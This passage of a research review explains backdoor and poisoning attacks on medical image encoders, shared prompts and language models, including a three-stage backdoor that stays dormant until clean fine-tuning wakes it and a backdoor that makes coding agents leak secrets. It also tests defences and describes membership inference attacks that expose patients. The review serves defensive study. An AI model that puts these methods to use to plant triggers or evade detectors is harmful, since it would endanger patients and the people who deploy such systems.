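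The dispute hardly matters for the hypothetical hospital with 4,000 scans, because 250 poisoned scans would be 6% of its data. It matters more for the university that pre-trains on several hundred thousand scans, where one dishonest technician could poison the encoder if success depends on the number of poisoned scans, but might achieve nothing if it depends on their share. Researchers could test this directly by training medical image models on datasets of different sizes with the same number of poisoned scans. Without such a test, Abtahi's claim about images is a plausible extension of the language-model results that a cautious hospital might plan for, but it should not be cited as an established fact.

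### What decides whether a backdoor survives

The hospital's choice of which layers to retrain strongly affects whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. Suppose the university's encoder contains a backdoor that gives every triggered scan an embedding close to that of a healthy scan. A hospital that uses linear probing trains only the classifier's 769 numbers, using clean embeddings, and the classifier correctly learns where healthy scans lie. A triggered scan's embedding falls in the same region, so the classifier labels it healthy even though nobody poisoned the classifier.

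Full fine-tuning can break this link because it changes the encoder's weights too. Latent Backdoor, a 2019 attack on image models, relied on the victim leaving part of the encoder unchanged. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) reports that the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the victim retrained all the layers.

Language models can also lose backdoors gradually. Souly and colleagues taught the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on only clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack's success declined slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. They compared only three such mixtures and drew no rule about which makes a backdoor last longest. They also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the instruction and safety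 training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

The other main factor in whether a backdoor survives is how closely the hospital's task matches the one the attacker expected. A backdoor built around the label "no pneumonia" may not work if the hospital trains the encoder to measure heart size, because that task has no such label. An attacker therefore has to guess how hospitals will use a model, and the more recent attacks build that guess into their design.

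### A backdoor that clean fine-tuning activates

Jin and colleagues designed their own attack to survive full fine-tuning. It also hides the backdoor in the meantime, so that the trigger has little effect on the encoder as published. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker guesses the hospital's task, collects similar images and fine-tunes several copies of the encoder in the way a hospital might. The attacker then searches for a faint pattern that pushes these copies towards the chosen label but doesn't affect the original encoder.
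2. The attacker trains the encoder to perform the expected task properly and to respond to the pattern. Other terms in the training keep the encoder close to its original state, so that it retains its general abilities.
3. The attacker trains the encoder to stop responding to the pattern, then publishes it.

When a victim fine-tunes the encoder on clean data, the response to the trigger returns. In a test with satellite photographs, the model gave the attacker's label to 0.01% of triggered images before fine-tuning and 87% afterward. The fine-tuned model also classified 93% of ordinary photographs correctly. An inspector who tested the encoder before fine-tuning would therefore have learned little, even if they knew the trigger.

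The medical test used Camelyon17, a public collection of microscope images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at several hospitals. The attacker's target label was "no tumour", because a missed cancer can delay treatment. The victim fine-tuned the model on images from three hospitals and tested it on images from a fourth. With ResNet-50, a widely used image model, accuracy at the fourth hospital was 88%. The trigger changed the model's output from "tumour" to "no tumour" for 71.8% of the tumour images, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With DINOv2, a newer encoder that classified 99% of clean images correctly, the trigger caused the same change for 40.5% of the tumour images.

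These flip rates are more informative than the usual attack success rate, which also counts images that the model would have given the attacker's label anyway. If half the test images show no tumour, a trigger that does nothing will score about 50%. On the same ResNet-50 test, Latent Backdoor had an attack success rate of 57% but flipped only 1.9% of the tumour images.

The medical results separate the hidden backdoor from older attacks less clearly than the satellite results do. Two older attacks flipped the labels of 58% and 63% of the tumour images in the ResNet-50 test, with wide margins of error, so fine-tuning on pathology images fails to remove several kinds of backdoor. It is also harder to tell whether the hidden backdoor was dormant before fine-tuning. In a related test, the ResNet-50 encoder carrying it labelled 58% of triggered pathology images "no tumour" at that stage, but it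 classified only 55% of ordinary images correctly, so much of that 58% could be due to chance.

The setting also favoured the attacker because their images came from the same public collection as the victim's, although no image appeared in both sets. In a real hospital, someone would have to add the pattern to a patient's digital slide before the model processed it, which requires access to the scanner, the image archive or the connection between them.

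#### Why the backdoor comes back

Jin and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They found that the backdoor returned more strongly when the encoder had learned the expected task well during the second stage. They think the trigger then relies on the same internal features as the real task, so clean fine-tuning preserves both. The correlation was moderate (0.54), and learning the task wasn't sufficient. Hibernated Backdoor, an older attack, also produced an encoder that performed the satellite task fairly well, yet its success rate after fine-tuning stayed below 20%.

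Whether the backdoor survived also depended on the trigger. When the team replaced the optimised pattern with random noise or regular waves, the encoder learned the backdoor, but clean fine-tuning largely erased it. Jin and colleagues' mathematical analysis gives conditions under which a trigger that works on the attacker's simulated copies will work on the victim's model. They state that it doesn't explain how clean fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor.

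#### How well the attacker must guess

The attacker has to anticipate the type of task and the meaning of the target label. Jin and colleagues give the example of pneumonia detection, for which an attacker could collect chest X-rays from a public source. This seems easy for many medical encoders. Hospitals that download a chest X-ray encoder will probably use it to look for a fairly short list of chest conditions, and the attacker can choose one.

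The attack can fail if the attacker's guess about the victim's data is too far off. In one experiment, the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers. The trigger flipped the model's prediction on 45% of images when the victim also used house numbers, but on only 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits. Both tasks used the same ten digits as labels, and the final model read 99% of the handwritten ones correctly, so the change in the images' appearance was enough to defeat the attack. Pathology slides from different hospitals evidently differ less than this, but it is unclear whether changing X-ray machines or moving from adult patients to children would alter the images enough to stop the attack.

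Fine-tuning on a large local dataset gives limited protection. In another test with house numbers, the attack still succeeded 55% of the time when the victim fine-tuned on about 200 times as many images as the attacker had.

Whether a backdoor survives can depend on the content of the victim's training data. When that data included correctly labelled clean copies of every image the attacker had poisoned, the backdoor disappeared. When it included clean copies of only a quarter or half of those images, the backdoor survived in some runs and disappeared in others. A hospital that adds public images to its own might therefore remove a backdoor by chance if the attacker had poisoned copies of the same public images.

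Retraining fewer weights didn't stop the hidden trigger from working in the one case Jin and colleagues tried. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to update 2.5% of the parameters in a small image model. The attack succeeded 55% of the time. They ran the experiment once and didn't test prompt learning.

### Seven defences against the dormant backdoor

Jin and colleagues tested seven published defences. Some scan a model for signs of a backdoor, some try to repair the model, and one filters suspicious inputs. All the results below come from satellite images. The first six rows are for ResNet-50, where the attack succeeded 87% of the time with no defence.

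| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches each class for a small change that would push any image into it | Flagged none of five hidden encoders and one of five fine-tuned models, but pointed to the wrong classes |
| DECREE | Searches for a small pattern that makes all embeddings alike | Flagged none of the ten |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images | Before fine-tuning: success later reached 60%. After fine-tuning: success fell to 20% and accuracy to 62%; retraining restored accuracy but raised success to 48% |
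| MIMIC | Trains a cleaned copy with the help of a reference encoder | Success fell below 4%, then rose to between 7% and 47% after more clean fine-tuning |
| MARTINI | Reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to resist it | Success was 82% after clean fine-tuning |
| DeDe | Rejects inputs that a second model reconstructs poorly | Rejected 79% of clean images; the attack succeeded on 96% of the images it accepted |
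| CLIP-Inspector | Reconstructs the trigger in CLIP-type models and uses it for repair | Flagged all five CLIP models; success fell to 2% with accuracy at 95% |

Because backdoors returned after Fine-Pruning and MIMIC, a hospital that repairs a model and later updates it with new scans could bring the backdoor back. A test that the model passed before the update therefore doesn't show that the updated version is safe. MIMIC also worked best with a trustworthy clean encoder as its reference, but a hospital that had one could usually adapt that encoder instead of repairing the suspect model.

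CLIP-Inspector is the exception. The attack's 2% success rate on the satellite dataset after repair shows no sign of the backdoor, since a model that spread its answers evenly across the 45 classes would give any one label to about 2.2% of images. CLIP-Inspector's designers built it for CLIP models adapted by prompt learning, and Jin and colleagues had to modify it for full fine-tuning. They give no false-alarm rate for clean CLIP models.

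That makes CLIP-Inspector the obvious candidate for tests on medical encoders, many of which copy CLIP's design. If the broader scanners find no backdoor, that is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Abtahi proposes a different method, flagging cases where several models disagree, but it is untested.

### Backdoors in shared prompts

Prompt learning creates a risk even when the encoder is sound. BAPLe, an attack that Hanif and colleagues published in 2024, hides the backdoor in the learned prompt. The attacker trains the prompt together with a faint noise pattern that is added to images, and leaves the model's image and text encoders unchanged. A hospital could confirm that its encoder is identical to the developer's original and still install the backdoor with a downloaded prompt.

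Khan and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A company could offer to train a prompt on a hospital's clean, labelled images and return a backdoored prompt, or an attacker could post a backdoored prompt in a public repository. In both cases, the attacker doesn't access the hospital's systems during training, but still needs a way to add the trigger to later images.

Khan and colleagues reproduced BAPLe on four medical models, using three chest X-ray datasets and three pathology datasets. More than 90% of triggered images received the attacker's label in 11 of the 12 combinations, and 82% did in the other. These tests excluded images that already belonged to the attacker's class. The attack needed only 32 training images per class, a handful of them poisoned. That is far fewer than the 100 to 500 samples in Abtahi's estimate, because an attacker who controls the training can adjust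 the trigger and the prompt to suit each other.

#### Transfer between medical models

Khan and colleagues then tested whether a backdoored prompt made for one medical model would work on another. They applied the prompt and its trigger to the second model without further training and compared the result with an attack built for that model.

On chest X-rays, backdoors made on MedCLIP lost less than 10 percentage points in success rate when transferred to BiomedCLIP, a model trained on a broader range of medical images, but those made on BiomedCLIP became much weaker on MedCLIP. Between the two pathology models, PLIP and QuiltNet, backdoors transferred about equally well in both directions. Transfer was weakest for images of colorectal tissue and strongest for DigestPath, a dataset of digestive-system tumours.

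On DigestPath, the transferred backdoor kept almost all its strength, but the prompt was substantially less accurate on clean images than one made for the receiving model. A hospital that tested the prompt would probably reject it for poor performance without suspecting an attack. The most worrying cases are when both the backdoor and the accuracy transfer, because tests on clean images would then raise no concern.

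#### Repair with a new prompt

Since the backdoor is in the prompt, Khan and colleagues try to remove it there. Their method, DePLe, keeps the suspect prompt as a fixed reference and learns a new one from a small set of clean, labelled images. Training rewards the new prompt for classifying those images correctly and for producing class embeddings far from those of the suspect prompt:

minimise (classification error) − (distance from the suspect prompt's class embeddings)

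The reasoning is that the attacker placed the suspect prompt's embeddings where triggered images would match the wrong class. Moving the prompt embeddings away from that region should break the match without changing the encoder.

The table shows the best and worst repairs for each type of image, with the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label.

| Model and dataset | Before repair | After repair | Accuracy on clean images |
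|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 99.6% | 5.1% | 81.3% → 83.3% |
| BiomedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 100% | 54.4% | 84.1% → 83.4% |
| PLIP, colorectal tissue | 98.2% | 21.2% | 87.8% → 94.3% |
| QuiltNet, colorectal tissue | 95.5% | 66.6% | 89.3% → 96.2% |

Across all 12 combinations, the median after repair was about 40%. Some of this may be ordinary error. On one pneumonia dataset, for example, the repaired MedCLIP classified only 68% of clean images correctly, so it would sometimes give the attacker's label without any trigger. The noise may also mislead the image encoder directly, whatever the prompt. Khan and colleagues found that triggered images had shifted embeddings, but these didn't form a single cluster, so scanners that look for one could miss the attack.

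DePLe usually beat four simple image filters, such as blurring and JPEG compression, which are meant to destroy the trigger before the image reaches the model. The filters did better in a few cases, mostly with QuiltNet. One filter, which moves pixels around, nearly halved MedCLIP's accuracy on the pneumonia dataset.

A hospital with enough clean images for DePLe could more simply throw away the suspect prompt and train another from scratch. The main comparisons don't show how much of the backdoor that would remove. Khan and colleagues report that the improvement in clean accuracy disappeared when they trained without the suspect prompt as a reference. They leave the study of attackers who know about DePLe to future work.

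### Persistence in language models

Studies of language models show that backdoors designed to last survive fine-tuning much better than ordinary ones. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They planted a trigger in models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews. The success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell from 100% to 70% in the smallest model, from 87% to 4% in a Llama model and from 46% to zero in the largest.

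In the P-Trojan attack, the attacker chooses a trigger for which the clean task and the backdoor call for similar changes to the model. Each step of clean training then tends to reinforce the backdoor or at least leave it in place. The backdoor still worked on 100% of triggered inputs after fine-tuning on clean reviews, and on 99–100% after further training on mathematics and programming.

That further training included some of the original film reviews, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. Without them, P-Trojan's success in the largest model fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell from 94% to 81%. The reviews had helped preserve both the model's original skill and the backdoor. A hospital that updates a note-reading model may also preserve a backdoor this way, since it will usually want the model to keep its earlier abilities.

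Using a larger model or training it for longer doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied programming agents, models that edit and run code. The backdoor made an agent issue a command that leaked passwords and similar secrets. The researchers fine-tuned the models on clean examples of solved tasks, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The table gives the attack success rate for an ordinary backdoor and for PersistBD, a version the team strengthened before release.

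| Model size | Ordinary: after fine-tuning | Ordinary: after reinforcement learning | PersistBD: after fine-tuning | PersistBD: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor's success rate began at 100%. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged. Even a low success rate can be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

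The attack damaged the largest model's performance on programming tasks. The model solved 33.7% of a set of tasks before the attack, but only 6.7% with the ordinary backdoor and 5.3% with PersistBD. A developer who compared either backdoored version with the published scores of the original would have noticed that something was wrong. So the experiment shows that a backdoor can persist in a model of this size, but not that an attacker can plant it without visible damage.

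#### Scanning language models

Detectors for language models can catch most triggered inputs, but they also raise false alarms. Cui and colleagues tested BadActs, which looks for unusual activity inside the model. It caught 99% of inputs that contained P-Trojan's trigger and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. *SilentCall* reports a sequence of checks that caught every attack in its test and wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless cases. If one input in 10,000 contained a trigger, BadActs would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack, and the sequence of checks would raise about 173. The two tests used different models and backdoors, so the difference in results may not carry over to a hospital's system.

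Other detectors examine the model before anyone uses it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) reports that triggers can capture a model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word influences how the others are processed. One of Lyu's detectors searches for this pattern. Another tries many possible triggers and looks for abnormal confidence in the model's final scores, which lets it work across different language tasks.

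Lyu also developed an attack that concentrates the model's attention on the trigger during training. This made the backdoor more effective, yet the backdoored models' average attention patterns were hard to tell from those of clean models. A detector that relies on a single sign of a backdoor may therefore fail once attackers know what that sign is.

Lyu's dissertation also includes BadCLM, an attack on language models that read a patient's notes from different times and support clinical decisions. The attacker adds triggers to some training notes, changes those notes' labels and steers the model's attention towards the triggers. The resulting model classifies ordinary notes correctly but gives the attacker's chosen answer when a note contains a trigger.

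BadCLM shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a clinical language model, but not whether the backdoor would survive if a second hospital fine-tuned the model on its own notes. Work on general language models suggests that any clinical test of survival should include backdoors designed to withstand fine-tuning, because testing only a plain backdoor could make fine-tuning look much safer than it is.

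## Membership inference and the patients it exposes

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. It endangers the patients whose records trained the model, whereas poisoning and backdoors endanger the patients the model will assess in future. Membership inference requires no tampering, so it can work on an accurate model from an honest supplier.

### When membership is itself a medical secret

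How much membership reveals depends on who is in the training data. If the university in the pneumonia example trained its encoder on everyone who had a chest X-ray there, membership shows little more than that someone was once a patient. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes that even this can reveal where a person received care.

Membership in a training dataset reveals much more about a patient when the dataset is narrow. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, mention a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so proof that someone's blood results were in that data shows that they had the disease, even though the results alone don't.

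Hellmich (2026), writing for the Technical University of Munich, quotes a hypothetical example from Knolle. A person recovers from cancer, lets researchers use their data and applies for supplementary health insurance years later. An attacker has discovered that a tumour model was trained on that person's data, and the insurer learns this through a third party. The applicant pays a higher premium and may never find out why.

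Removing names from the training data doesn't prevent membership inference, because the attacker already knows whose record they hold. In *De-identification is not enough*, a membership attack reached an AUC of 0.79 against a model trained on de-identified clinical notes.

### Two groups of patients

A downstream model has two sets of training data, and an attacker may be interested in either. The university's patients are in the pre-training data, and the hospital's are in the 4,000 scans used for adaptation.

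Anyone can run membership inference tests for the university's patients directly on the public checkpoint. If the university had kept its encoder private and let customers query only adapted versions, an attacker would have to detect pre-training records through those versions. This is difficult because an adapted model may not have the label that a record carried in pre-training.

Abascal, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, describe an attack that uses a fine-tuned model's outputs to infer whether a record was in its pre-training data. They put imitation models through both pre-training and fine-tuning, some with the record in the pre-training data and some without. They then trained a separate classifier to tell the two groups apart from their full lists of output probabilities. The attack succeeded on general images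 and text, so fine-tuning doesn't necessarily hide the pre-training data, but these results don't show how well the attack would work on a medical encoder.

The hospital's own patients are easier to target because their labelled scans directly trained the classifier the attacker can query. Most of the medical evidence concerns patients in this position.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on. High confidence alone proves little, though, because a model may be sure about an obvious pneumonia that it has never encountered. The likelihood-ratio attack, set out in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), deals with this by working out what confidence to expect for that particular record. In its full form, it has four steps:

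1. The attacker trains many reference models that resemble the target in design and training data. Half of them train on the record in question and half don't.
2. The attacker runs the record through every reference model and notes each one's confidence *p* in the correct answer. The attacker converts this to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), because log-odds roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker calculates the mean and standard deviation for each group. This gives one bell curve for models trained with the record (μ1 and σ1) and another for models trained without it (μ0 and σ0).
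4. The attacker queries the real model once and checks which curve is higher at the value it returns.

Suppose models trained with a certain scan classify it with mean log-odds of 2.0, or 88% confidence, and models trained without it have a mean of 1.0, or 73%. Both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. For this scan, the hospital's server returns "pneumonia: 0.87", which is 1.9 in log-odds. That score is about five times as likely from a model trained with the scan as from one trained without it, so it is evidence of membership. A score of 0.73 would have been evidence against membership by more than 7 to 1.

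An auditor who wants to know how exposed a record is can repeat this comparison over many target models. Knolle and colleagues use the fact that, for two bell curves, the result has a simple formula:

AUC = Φ((μ1 − μ0) ÷ √(σ1² + σ0²))

Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. The AUC is the probability that a model trained with the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. The table compares the scan above with one that barely affects the model.

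| | Distinctive scan | Ordinary scan |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with and without the record | 2.0 and 1.0 | 2.0 and 1.9 |
| Standard deviations | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Calculation | Φ(1.0 ÷ 0.707) = Φ(1.41) | Φ(0.1 ÷ 0.707) = Φ(0.14) |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Members detected at 1% false positives | 37% | 1.7% |

### Exposed patients behind a reassuring average

In June 2026, Knolle and colleagues published one of the first audits of medical models to measure this risk patient by patient in *Nature*. For each of seven datasets, they trained 200 target models, each on a random half of the patients, so every patient was in the training data of 100 models and absent from the other 100.

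| Dataset | Records | Patients | Models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest conditions |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density |
| FairVision | 28,542 eye images | 28,542 | Eye disease |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Benign, malignant or not a tumour |
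| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Heart conditions |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Hospital admission |

The team divided the data by patient because many people contributed several similar records. Early trials divided it by record, so one scan could be left out of the training data while another from the same person stayed in, which made the attack look weaker than it was. Each patient's score was the highest among their records, since an attacker needs only one record to expose the patient.

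Across all seven datasets, the attack's average success was close to guessing, yet each dataset had a small group of highly vulnerable patients. For some of them, the attack was almost perfect. An average can hide such patients. If 9,990 patients have an AUC of 0.5 and ten have 0.99, the mean is 0.5005.

Security researchers often report how many members an attack detects at a very low false-positive rate. This measure is stricter, but it still averages over all the records, so it can hide one that is much easier to detect. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Aerni and colleagues in which an attack with a 0.1% false-positive rate detected 4% of members on average but detected one particular record 99.9% of the time.

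Knolle and colleagues took steps against overfitting, which is when a model fits its training data much better than new data, and their models' diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of published results. But the main models had only about 1.5 million parameters and used images of just 64 by 64 pixels. Many clinical models are larger and use higher-resolution images.

#### Larger models

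The team tested several larger models on the skin images. The table shows the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95.

| Model | Patients with near-perfect attack success |
|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (WRN-28-2) | None |
| Larger convolutional network (WRN-40-4) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, images of 64 × 64 pixels | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer, images of 128 × 128 pixels | 1 in 10 |

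Knolle and colleagues attribute the increase to model capacity. However, the last two rows are the same vision transformer at different image sizes, so the hundredfold jump between them came with higher-resolution images rather than a bigger network. The 128-pixel model was also pre-trained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs. The team tuned the training settings for the smallest model and used them for all the others, where better settings might have reduced memorisation. The skin dataset doesn't identify patients, so the team counted each image as a separate person.

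Exposure also rose with model size on the CheXpert X-rays, though the attacks were generally less successful. The vision transformers exposed patients in this dataset more than the convolutional networks did, and diagnosed less accurately.

#### How reliable the patient scores are

The scores are probably somewhat too high. Jälkö and colleagues showed that reference models trained on random halves of one fixed dataset resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. This makes the standard deviations too small, which inflates the AUC.

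When training sets use half the available data, the simplest correction doubles the variance. This would lower the distinctive scan's AUC from 0.92 to 0.84, and an AUC of 0.95 would fall to 0.88. The correction worked well on pathology images but tended to overcorrect on census data, so the true values may lie between the corrected and uncorrected ones. Knolle and colleagues would count fewer near-perfect attacks after the correction, but an AUC of 0.88 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

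Taking each patient's highest score adds a smaller bias, because patients with more records have more chances to score high by luck. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) measured this effect by assigning membership at random. Only 1% of patients then scored above about 0.61, so this kind of luck can't account for scores of 0.95.

### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues compared the most vulnerable 1% of records in four of the datasets with each dataset as a whole. In the emergency department data, records from patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common in this group than in the whole dataset. Records from Black patients were 31% more common, and those from patients with cancer were 18% more common.

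The differences were larger in the mammograms. Images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable records as in the dataset overall, and images of extremely dense breasts were more than eight times as common. The models were trained only to predict breast density, without tumour labels.

Rarity probably explains much of this. If a scan looks like thousands of others, removing it hardly changes the model, because the others contain similar information. A scan with a rare finding may be the only example of its kind, so the model's confidence in it depends heavily on whether it was in the training data. Nearly all the groups with a large excess contributed less than 20% of a dataset's records. However, the overall correlation between group size and exposure was only weak to moderate, and in the mammography data the differences between racial groups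 may reflect differences in breast density.

Askari and Golnari found almost no connection between how much chest X-ray encoders capture about a patient's sex, age and race and how easily the patient can be singled out. On CheXpert, how clearly an embedding revealed these traits didn't predict how exposed the patient was. Removing much of the demographic information from the embeddings left the attack about as successful as before. Patients with unusual findings, or with embeddings unlike anyone else's, were more exposed.

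This makes it hard for a hospital to predict which patients need protection. It could check every demographic group and still miss a patient from the majority group whose scan is unusual.

### How adaptation affects the hospital's own patients

Askari and Golnari's main experiment closely resembles the pneumonia example. They left several encoders unchanged and trained small classifiers on the embeddings of about 5,250 patients at a time. Some classifiers were linear, as in linear probing. The others had an extra layer of 512 units and were trained for 30 passes over the data.

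| Encoder and classifier (CheXpert) | Diagnostic AUC | Membership AUC, all records | Patients with membership AUC of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP, extra layer | 0.731 | 0.698 | 2.9% |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| RAD-DINO, extra layer | 0.766 | 0.907 | 59.6% |

With RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on radiology images, the extra layer exposed most of the patients and didn't improve diagnosis. Training the larger classifier for 5 passes instead of 30 lowered its membership AUC to 0.694, the same as the linear classifier's.

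Linear probing therefore reduces the risk to the hospital's patients but doesn't remove it, even though it trains so few parameters. RAD-DINO's pre-training data included CheXpert, so these results may overstate the leakage from a hospital whose scans were not in that data. On a second dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the extra layer again increased the share of highly exposed patients, from 1.5% to 16.8%.

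These results show that a hospital that trains a larger classifier for too long can expose its patients without improving the model's performance. They qualify a wider claim by Knolle and colleagues, who argue that some trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable because a model has to fit unusual records to diagnose unusual patients well. That may still be true of the best possible model.

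### What an attacker needs

Kaissis, one of the study's senior researchers, told Hellmich that an attacker needs access to the model, a record to test and their own computers running models based on similar data. An attacker could obtain all three.

An attacker may need only one query, which any clinician with a login could make. The attack as described needs the model's confidence, so a service that showed only a diagnosis would be harder to attack. Federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data, does not protect against this attack because the attacker queries the finished model.

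An attacker doesn't need a patient's complete record. Knolle and colleagues repeated the attack on emergency visits using only 20 of the 64 items in each record, including age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. For electrocardiograms, they used the signal from one lead instead of 12. The attack generally became weaker, but some patients remained highly exposed.

Even a record from a later visit may reveal that a patient's earlier records were used in training. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on a patient's old records changed a model's predictions on that patient's new ones. With a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predictions changed significantly for 93.5% of the emergency records used in training and for 2.25% of later records from the same patients. A later record would therefore seldom be enough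 for an attack on that model. For electrocardiograms, however, the team found some effects more than 25 years after the patient's last record used in training.

Training a model on a patient's records can harm that patient even without an attacker. In simulated use, models were more likely to miss a patient's new condition if they had trained on that patient's records from before it developed. De-identification makes the problem harder to avoid, because the hospital can't easily tell which returning patients were in the training data.

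#### An attack with downloaded models

A determined attacker could do the computing needed for even the last requirement, models trained on similar data. Knolle and colleagues used about 900 hours on one graphics processor for all their experiments. RMIA, a newer version of the likelihood-ratio attack, takes far less computing and needs only one or two reference models.

The team used RMIA on two public chest X-ray models from the TorchXRayVision library. One was trained on CheXpert, from Stanford, and the other on MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston. The only reference model was a third from the same library, trained on PadChest, a Spanish dataset. The team trained no models itself, and the attack could run on an ordinary computer.

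The test of each target model used 25,000 records from each of the two American datasets. For the CheXpert model, the CheXpert records counted as members and the MIMIC-CXR records as non-members. The roles were reversed for the MIMIC-CXR model. The attack's AUC was 0.61 on the CheXpert model and 0.65 on the MIMIC-CXR model.

Knolle and colleagues caution that members and non-members came from different hospitals, so these scores aren't comparable with those from the usual test, which draws both groups from the same data. An attack could succeed partly by recognising that a scan looks like the hospital's other scans, without detecting whether that scan was in the training data. They argue that real attackers would face the same mixture of sources. That's reasonable if the attacker only wants to know which hospital a record came from. But an insurer that already knows where the applicant was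 treated would need to tell members from non-members at the same hospital, which this test doesn't measure. The test also measures average success, so it doesn't show how many individual patients were exposed.

### What a positive result proves

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel et al., 2026) makes the strongest case that researchers have exaggerated the threat. Jebreel and colleagues tested the likelihood-ratio attack on everyday photographs, traffic signs and shopping records. On one set of photographs, the attack's AUC was 0.765 against a model with standard training. Stronger measures against overfitting reduced this to 0.658, and also starting from a pre-trained model reduced it to 0.566. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy rose from 93.6% to 97.0%.

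This is encouraging for hospitals, which usually start from a pre-trained model anyway. It doesn't refute Knolle and colleagues, because the results are averages over all records and the medical models were also protected against overfitting. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the attack behaved differently on networks trained from scratch than on networks with only the last layer adapted, so results from one setting may not hold in the other.

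Jebreel and colleagues' other objection is harder to answer. Most experiments assume that half of the records under test were in the training data. In reality, members may be a tiny share of the people an attacker is interested in, so false positives can outnumber correct results. If π is the share of members among the candidates, the probability that a positive result is correct is:

π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

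The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack detects, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. For records like the distinctive scan, the attack has a TPR of 37% at an FPR of 1%. A positive result is then 97% likely to be correct if half the candidates are members, but 27% likely if only 1 in 100 are.

Attackers also have to choose a threshold for flagging records using their own reference models, and Jebreel and colleagues found that these thresholds transferred poorly to the target model. The records flagged at the strictest thresholds changed considerably when they retrained the models, so a hospital should be wary of an audit that names its vulnerable patients from a single run. The ranking of records from most to least exposed was more stable.

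A doubtful result can still do harm. Insurers set prices by probability, so they could charge an applicant more if the estimated chance that the applicant belonged to a cancer cohort rose from 1% to 27%. The hypothetical applicant in Hellmich's article never gets to court, where a 27% chance would be weak evidence.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how far one record or one patient can change a model, whatever the data contains. In the usual method, the developer calculates how each record would adjust the weights at every training step, caps the size of that adjustment and adds random noise to the total. Hellmich quotes Kaissis describing this as small modifications to the training data, but the study added the noise to the weight updates, not the records.

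A training method *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *X* and *X*′ that differ in one record, and any set *E* of possible models:

Pr[*M*(*X*) is in *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*X*′) is in *E*] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Knolle and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of records in the dataset.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *X* contain the patient's record and *X*′ lack it, and let *E* be all the models for which the attacker would conclude "member". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate:

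true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With differential privacy at ε = 1, δ near zero and a 1% false positive rate, the attacker can detect at most 2.7% of members. Without differential privacy, the detection rate for the distinctive scan was 37%. If 1 in 100 candidates is a member, a positive result at this 2.7% limit raises the probability of membership from 1% to only about 2.7%.

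The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 3, the limit at 1% false positives is 20%. At ε = 5, the formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit. A supplier's claim to have used differential privacy therefore means little unless the supplier also states ε.

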